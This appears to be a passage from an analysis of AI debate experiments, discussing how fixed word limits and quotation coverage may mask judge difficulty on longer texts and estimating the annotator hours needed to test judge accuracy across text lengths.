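Fixed word limits also hide any growth in the judge's effort. If every debate ends at 900 words, the judge reads the same amount whether the story has 5,000 words or 500,000, and any extra difficulty would show up as lower accuracy. The quotations in Michael's debates covered only 3.5% of each story, which his team took as a promising sign for much larger bodies of text. But quotations of the same length, about 970 characters, would cover less than 0.04% of a text a hundred times as long, and nobody knows whether that would be enough.

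Directly testing whether judges become less accurate on longer texts looks feasible. If judges are right 88% of the time on short texts, an experimenter would need about 770 judgements per length to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 83% on longer ones. At nine minutes per judgement, that is roughly 115 hours per length. Testing four lengths would take about 460 hours, less than half the annotator time that Khan's team reported.

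If accuracy did fall, the judges might not be the cause. In two thirds of the debates that Khan's judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. Finding that passage is harder in a longer text. The honest side in the 2020 physics debates similarly struggled to find the flawed step. To separate the judge's difficulty from the debater's, the experimenter would therefore also need debates in which the honest side already knows the decisive passage.
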